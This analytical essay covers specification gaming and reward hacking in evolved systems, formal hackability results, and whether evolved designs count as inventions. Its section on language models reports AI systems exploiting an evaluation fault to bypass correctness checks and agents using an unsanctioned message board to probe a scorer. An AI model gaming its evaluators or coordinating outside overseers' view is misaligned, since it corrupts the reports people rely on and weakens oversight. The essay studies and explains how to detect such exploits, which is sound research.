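Braking software that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 exploited the simulator's arithmetic. The software was meant to bring planes to a stop as they landed on an aircraft carrier. A plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Good solutions had to limit the stress on the plane, the equipment and the pilot. Feldt expected evolving them to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

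These solutions applied so much force that the number representing it overflowed. A 16-bit counter, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. The simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero and so calculated that the plane had suffered no stress. Feldt's goal was sensible, but the simulator miscalculated how well these solutions met it.

The evolved radio needed neither a missing condition in a software test nor faulty arithmetic. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe how Layzell evolved physical circuits from ten transistors connected by programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles a second. Transistors are extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise.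 Above 60 cycles a second, the fitness function was:

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is the desired frequency and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, so it rewards a steady signal. The formula doesn't require the circuit to generate that signal itself.

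Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were steady enough to earn a good score over 2 milliseconds. Many of the circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

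The genuine oscillators raise a harder question. Some of them stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They generated a signal at the right frequency, as Layzell wanted, but depended on conditions that happened to hold in his laboratory. Whether we call this gaming depends on whether he intended the circuits to work elsewhere. (Bird and Layzell valued the radio itself as a new kind of sensor, so gaming an objective may not prevent a result from being an invention.)

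The Avida case involved a test that determined which organisms to delete, rather than a score to maximise. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs become robust to harmful mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the run and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, he deleted it. Copying speeds in the population stayed constant at first, then began to rise.

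Ofria deleted mutants that copied faster in a test environment, which always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly in the main environment, so they passed. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but the organisms did not need to understand the test, because the deletions spared any mutant that was faster only outside it.

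Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Copying speeds still rose, because organisms evolved to perform speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria tested only new mutants, so the unmutated descendants of a mutant that passed would keep its advantage without another test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

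### When a proxy can mislead

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what designers really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an improvement on the proxy could make the true result worse. They work within reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

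J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. The walker and the column are such a pair if the true reward is distance walked.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The last row of this table adds a policy that involves chance.

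| Policy | Proxy counts attic only | Proxy counts attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it scores the first policy above the second, while the owner prefers the second. The two-room proxy is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, because a higher proxy score then means at least one more clean room out of the two, which is enough to make up for a dirty kitchen. But if the robot can also act at random, the two-room proxy scores the first policy above the third, even though the third is better for the owner.

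Their main theorem generalises this problem. If all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if either reward function treats all policies as equally good. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If those frequencies can change slightly in any direction, and the two reward functions don't increase in the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

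Skalse and colleagues prove that when the number of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave identically, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. Programs of limited length that use no randomness form a finite set, so the impossibility result doesn't directly apply to them. Still, a designer can know that such a proxy exists without knowing how to write one.

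The theorem also does not show that agents will game every hackable proxy. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some possible behaviour solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, yet a robot is very unlikely to discover that behaviour while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, which can make a hackable proxy safer to use.

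*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking using a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022.

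The definition would classify two of the exploits above differently, assuming their proxies meet the correlation requirement. GenProg's empty list counts as reward hacking if the base policy is the original program, because that program sometimes sorted correctly. The falling column may not count if the base policy is a random creature that can't walk either. The definition identifies optimisation that makes things worse, but can miss optimisation that achieves nothing useful without making things worse.

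### Gaming without a score

Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in the specification of a task. In this broader sense, agents under implicit selection can game a specification even though they have no written objective. They do so when they survive in a way that defeats the purpose of their world's rules.

In PolyWorld, a simulated ecology from the early 1990s, agents have colour vision and neural networks, and they can move, eat, mate and fight. Every action uses energy, and dead agents become food. In early versions, parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring, so each birth added energy to the world. In some populations, agents evolved to stay close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another.

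PolyWorld's "indolent cannibals" still evolved when its designer removed the food that dead agents normally left behind, so the behaviour did not depend on eating offspring. The designer concluded that the main benefit was having mates nearby. The free energy that newborns received also clearly helped, because the behaviour became much rarer once parents had to supply that energy themselves. These results are compatible, because free births can help a lineage even if no agent eats the newborns.

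This is a reasonable example of gaming in the broader sense, because the energy rules were supposed to make agents find food to survive and reproduce, and free births partly removed that need. By contrast, Tierra's parasites did not defeat the purpose of Ray's rules, because he wanted to see what would evolve.

PolyWorld's selection was sometimes explicit. Until a population could sustain itself, the simulator could use a temporary fitness function that rewarded eating, mating, moving and living a full life. This may have helped the cannibals that appeared in some runs become established. Once a population was self-sustaining, survival was the only criterion.

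Without a score, researchers need another way to detect exploits. PolyWorld tracks the energy that enters and leaves the world as food, and calculates (in − out) / (in + out). This ratio should settle near zero if the world conserves energy, so a persistent imbalance can reveal an unintended source of energy even if nobody has identified the behaviour that exploits it.

### Language models and their evaluators

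Evaluation code remains a weak point when language models write the variants. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary optimisation. It converts code written for the machine-learning library PyTorch into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana AI's claim that the kernels were as much as 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own.

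Outside users soon disputed the results. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one of them measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI noted that Sakana AI's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let kernels avoid the correctness check.

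Some of the speed-ups may be real despite the fault. But even rare errors can dominate the top results, because selection favours the highest scores. Suppose a system produces 990 correct kernels, each at most 3 times as fast as the original, and 10 incorrect ones that the check misses and that appear to be 50 times as fast. Only 1% of the kernels are wrong, but they take all of the top ten places. The largest apparent speed-ups therefore need the most careful checking.

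*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies specification gaming in GPU kernels and other algorithms. It compares the score agents try to improve against their results on held-out tasks. If the score rises but the held-out results do not improve, researchers know that the apparent gain is unreliable even if they have not found an exploit. Ordinary overfitting to the cases used to improve the code could also produce this pattern, so someone still has to inspect the code to find the cause.

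METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that language-model agents from OpenAI had communicated during an evaluation through an unsanctioned shared message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

Unlike Sims's columns and Layzell's circuits, these agents often write out their reasoning, so investigators can look for such motives in it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A written rationale is useful evidence, but it may not give the real cause of the behaviour, so researchers still need to test what happens when they change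 the scorer.

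## Whether evolved novelty counts as invention

Whether a result like Layzell's evolved radio counts as an invention depends on what we require of an invention and whether a process without a mind can meet those requirements.

### What an invention requires

Philosophers mostly treat this as a question about creativity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts technological inventions among creative products. The most common definition of creativity requires novelty and usefulness, according to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2019). Boden adds surprise as a third requirement. Lehman and colleagues apply the two-part definition to evolution, and they think it would be parochial to deny that evolution is creative if we would call a person creative for making the same things.

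The philosopher Berys Gaut thinks that creativity also requires agency. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes his example of someone who knocks over some paints, which happen to form a beautiful picture on a canvas. The picture is new, valuable and surprising, but Gaut denies that the person was creative, because the result was pure luck. Other philosophers defend the agency requirement by pointing out that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we praise people only for what they are responsible for. Gaut also requires understanding and skill.

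Retention and reuse also matter in judging whether a novelty is an invention. A useful novelty that disappears immediately is hard to tell from an accident. If descendants keep it, or other agents or engineers build on it, we have better evidence that it works. Surprise matters less, since the wheel is still an invention even though it no longer surprises anyone.

### "It was already in the search space"

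The designers of an evolving population choose its primitives and rules, so a sceptic might argue as follows:

1. The primitives and rules determine everything that could ever appear in a run.
2. Whatever could appear was therefore already there when the run began.
3. Nobody can invent what is already there. They can only find it.

The claim about primitives and rules is true of a closed simulation, where the code determines everything that happens, but not of Layzell's radio, because the signals it seems to have picked up were not on his list of parts.

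The argument's main mistake is to treat programs that could appear as if they already existed. The alphabet determines every page that could be printed in English, but the people who developed it did not write the novels printed with it. Most machines also combine familiar parts, so if this argument shows that evolution did not invent any of its EQU programs, it also shows that nobody invented those machines.

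A list of primitives does little to determine which program evolves. The first EQU program in the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced had 60 instructions. Avida's 26 instructions allow 26⁶⁰, or about 8 × 10⁸⁴, programs of that length, and singling out one of them takes 60 × log₂ 26, or about 282 bits. Finding any program that performs EQU takes fewer bits, since many programs can do it. The designers' rewards helped the search but did not specify the instructions or their order.

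The sceptic is still right that evolution deserves more credit for some results than for others. It deserves little for the one-byte self-copier in Forth, for example. We can estimate the designers' share of the credit by checking how rare working solutions are, how close they are to the starting agents, and whether they still evolve when some of the designers' help is removed.

### "Evolution has no intentions"

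Gaut's requirement leads to a different objection:

1. An inventor must intend the result, or at least understand it.
2. Mutations arise without regard to what they will be good for, and selection has no goal of its own.
3. Mutation and selection therefore cannot invent anything.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that human creative thought also works by blind variation and selective retention. In his account, people try out ideas and keep the ones that pass some test. He called the variation "blind" because the thinker cannot know in advance which ideas will work, though some ideas may be more likely to occur than others.

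An expert's guesses are much better than chance, but Campbell argued that expertise stores the results of earlier trials and so also comes from blind variation. This makes it hard to deny that evolution invents just because its variations are blind. His account still leaves a difference between people, who usually test ideas because they want to solve a problem, and the programs in Avida, which had no wants.

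Dennett rejects the demand for understanding. His phrase "competence without comprehension" describes the ability to do something well without knowing how or why it works. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds though none of them has a plan. In his view, human understanding is itself built from many such competences and comes in degrees. If so, understanding is only one way to produce good designs.

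Pearson and colleagues think the spilled paint doesn't count as creative because it is a fluke, not because nobody intended it. They treat creativity as an ability to produce new and valuable things more than once, by a process that isn't purely random. Intention is good evidence of this ability, but so is repeated success. Knocking over the paints again would probably just make a mess. EQU, by contrast, evolved in nearly half of the populations that could earn all nine rewards.

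Pearson and colleagues also require the results to vary, since they would not call a machine creative if it kept producing the same picture. Avida meets this requirement reasonably well. Its populations reached EQU by different routes, and organisms in other experiments evolved to learn from cues or count their steps. But people set up each of these tasks, so the evidence that Avida can solve problems is stronger than the evidence that it can find them.

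(Pearson and colleagues also cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news. They acknowledge that some of these writers may be denying that AI is creative.)

The point about praise is harder to answer. We can admire a parasite in Tierra, but we can't hold it responsible for anything, so it makes little sense to give it credit. If an invention must have an inventor who deserves credit, evolution alone has never produced an invention. The designers may deserve some credit. Pearson and colleagues argue that programmers can't have intended outputs they did not foresee. This goes too far, because an engineer can intend a device to do a job without foreseeing what it will look like.

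The answer also depends on how much agency the objection requires. Some theorists cited by Pearson and colleagues attribute agency to any system that pursues goals, conscious or not. The seekers in hide-and-seek might qualify as agents in this sense, since training shaped their behaviour around finding hiders. But they would not count as inventors if invention requires understanding, because their skills barely transferred to other tasks.

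### "Exploiting a fault is not inventing"

Many of the most surprising evolved results took advantage of a bug or a badly written score. One could object to calling them inventions on these grounds:

1. An exploit succeeds only because the designers made a mistake.
2. It therefore achieves nothing of value.
3. An invention must achieve something of value.

This treats value to the designers as the only kind of value. A burglar who devises a new way to open a lock has invented something, even though the locksmith did not want it. Pearson and colleagues similarly argue that the design of torture instruments can be creative as well as cruel.

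Two independent questions help here: is the mechanism new, and does the result serve the designers' purpose?

| | Serves the designers' purpose | Does not serve it |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | The six-legged robot that walks on its elbows | The evolved radio |
| Familiar mechanism | A robot that evolves the textbook way to steer towards a light | GenProg's empty list |

The radio shows that gaming a score and inventing something can coincide. The circuit met Layzell's formula in an unintended way, but it also seems to use the tracks on its board for a new purpose, as an aerial. It would receive radio signals even if no one were scoring it.

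To check whether an exploit is an invention, we can ask what the agent could still do without the faulty score. GenProg's program can only return an empty list, Feldt's braking software can brake an aircraft dangerously hard, and Sims's column can fall over. These exploits surprised the people who ran the experiments, but they are not inventions in any interesting sense.

Box surfing is a less clear case because it depends on a quirk of the simulated physics, not of the score. It is a real way of getting around in the simulation, and would remain one if nobody rewarded the seekers, but it would be useless to a robot in a real room. It is fair to call it new and useful within the simulation.

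### Koza's standard and NASA's antenna

Engineers have tried to avoid the question of agency by judging only the result. John Koza, who pioneered genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs), and his colleagues drew up eight criteria, any one of which is enough to call an automatically produced result "human-competitive". For example, the result could match or improve on a patented invention, be publishable as a new scientific result in its own right, equal the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or win a regulated competition against people or human-written programs.

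This standard is a better measure of ability than of novelty, since a result can qualify by duplicating an old patent. Koza's systems evolved several circuits that people had already patented. The systems started from random circuits and had no access to the patents, so the match was good evidence of an ability to design. A match would be weaker evidence for a language model, which might be reproducing a patent from its training data.

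NASA's evolved antenna is probably the best-known result to meet Koza's standard. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved it for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. The genome was a set of instructions for extending and bending a wire. A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate, and the fitness function compared this with the mission's requirements. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, the team revised the fitness function and evolved a new design.

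The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and it is hard to imagine an engineer drawing it. Nobody could dismiss it as an exploit of the simulator, because the team built it and measured its performance before it flew. The physics was ordinary, but the shape was new. The engineers had intended only that the antenna meet the mission's requirements.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The system evolved a program that searched for multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods directly, and the changes to that program took 15 mutations.

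The usual rule for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice, first to the blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. The same method works for larger matrices, and the reduction grows with each level of blocks. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.81 if the 4 × 4 step takes 49, and as n^2.79 if it takes 48.

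Critics soon pointed to earlier work. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* explains that Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and that Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970. cp4space (2022) had also mentioned Winograd's "little-known" method, well before AlphaEvolve. The method relies on this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right side has three multiplications and the left side has only two, but a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so we can calculate each once and use it for several entries. This takes 8 multiplications for the first matrix, 8 for the second and 32 for the mixed products, or 48 in all.

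Multiplying out the right side produces b₂a₂ where we need a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's method doesn't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does, so Winograd and Waksman had solved an easier problem. The confusion was partly DeepMind's fault, because a sentence in the introduction to its paper could suggest that nobody had used fewer than 49 multiplications in 56 years.

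A more serious precedent is Kaporin's (2024) *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*. The Brent equations are the conditions that a matrix multiplication method of this kind must satisfy. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) credits Kaporin with a complex 48-multiplication algorithm in 2024, but Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such algorithm. The disagreement may be about what counts as a solution. A reference in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* describes Kaporin's scheme as correct "up to the floating point tolerance", which suggests a numerical check rather than an exact proof.

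AlphaEvolve found a new algorithm, even if Kaporin was first to reach 48. Two algorithms are equivalent if standard transformations turn one into the other, and Moran and colleagues proved that no algorithm with real coefficients is equivalent to Kaporin's. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) presents an algorithm with rational coefficients that is equivalent to AlphaEvolve's. Rational numbers are real, so AlphaEvolve's algorithm cannot be equivalent to Kaporin's. This difference also makes it unlikely that the language models were simply recalling Kaporin's work.

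The value of the result was also in doubt. Davis (2025) observed in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications for real matrices. The rational version removed this problem later the same month.

Other people have kept improving the algorithm. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reduced its rounding errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of additions and other fast operations. For large matrices, its best version needs about 5.7 × n^2.79 operations, compared with 7 × n^2.79 for the best version from 2025 and 5 × n^2.81 for the best version of Strassen's method. If we compare only these leading terms, the new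 method beats Strassen's for matrices with more than about 4,500 rows, down from about 7 billion.

This is strong evidence of reuse, though the practical benefit is uncertain. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* notes that the straightforward method is usually fastest in practice because it uses memory better.

One algorithm is little evidence of how reliably AlphaEvolve can produce others. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reports that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Davis complained that the team had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution, and had not reported how much human effort or computing each attempt took. He was right to object, because a claim about ability depends on the failures as well as the successes.

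### Who can be named on a patent

Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries and named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, report that the US patent office's current guidance reaffirms the ruling. According to USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), the same standard of inventorship applies whether or not people used AI. The guidance replaced a 2024 version, but Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both relied on the same case law.

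These rulings determine whose name can go on an application. Examiners decide separately whether a design is new by comparing it with earlier work. The US court did not decide whether the designs Thaler attributed to DABUS were new, because the lack of a human inventor was enough to reject his applications. Its ruling therefore gives us no reason to deny that an evolved design is new.

### Six cases

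In the following table, an invention must have a new mechanism or design, be useful to someone, and last or find further use. An asterisk marks a verdict that could change if invention also requires agency or understanding.

| Case | What was new | What it does | Kept or reused? | Intended or understood? | Invention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's parasite | A way to reproduce with a neighbour's code, new to Ray's programs but not to nature | Lets a short program reproduce | Spread until resistant hosts and hyperparasites evolved | No | Yes* |
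| EQU in Avida | The programs, but not the function | Earns extra processor time | Kept by selection | The experimenters chose the function, but not how to perform it | Yes, for the programs* |
| Box surfing | A way to travel that the researchers had not foreseen | Carries seekers into forts | Used until hiders locked the boxes | Goal-directed, with little sign of understanding | Yes, within its own world* |
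| Toppling column | Only the use of falling to earn a score | Nothing beyond raising the score | Kept until Sims changed the trial | No | No |
| NASA's antenna | The shape | Sends and receives a satellite's signals | NASA flew it | Engineers intended the function, but not the shape | Yes* |
| AlphaEvolve's algorithm | The algorithm, though perhaps not the record of 48 | Saves multiplications | Mathematicians adapted and improved it | Engineers chose the goal, but not the method | Yes* |
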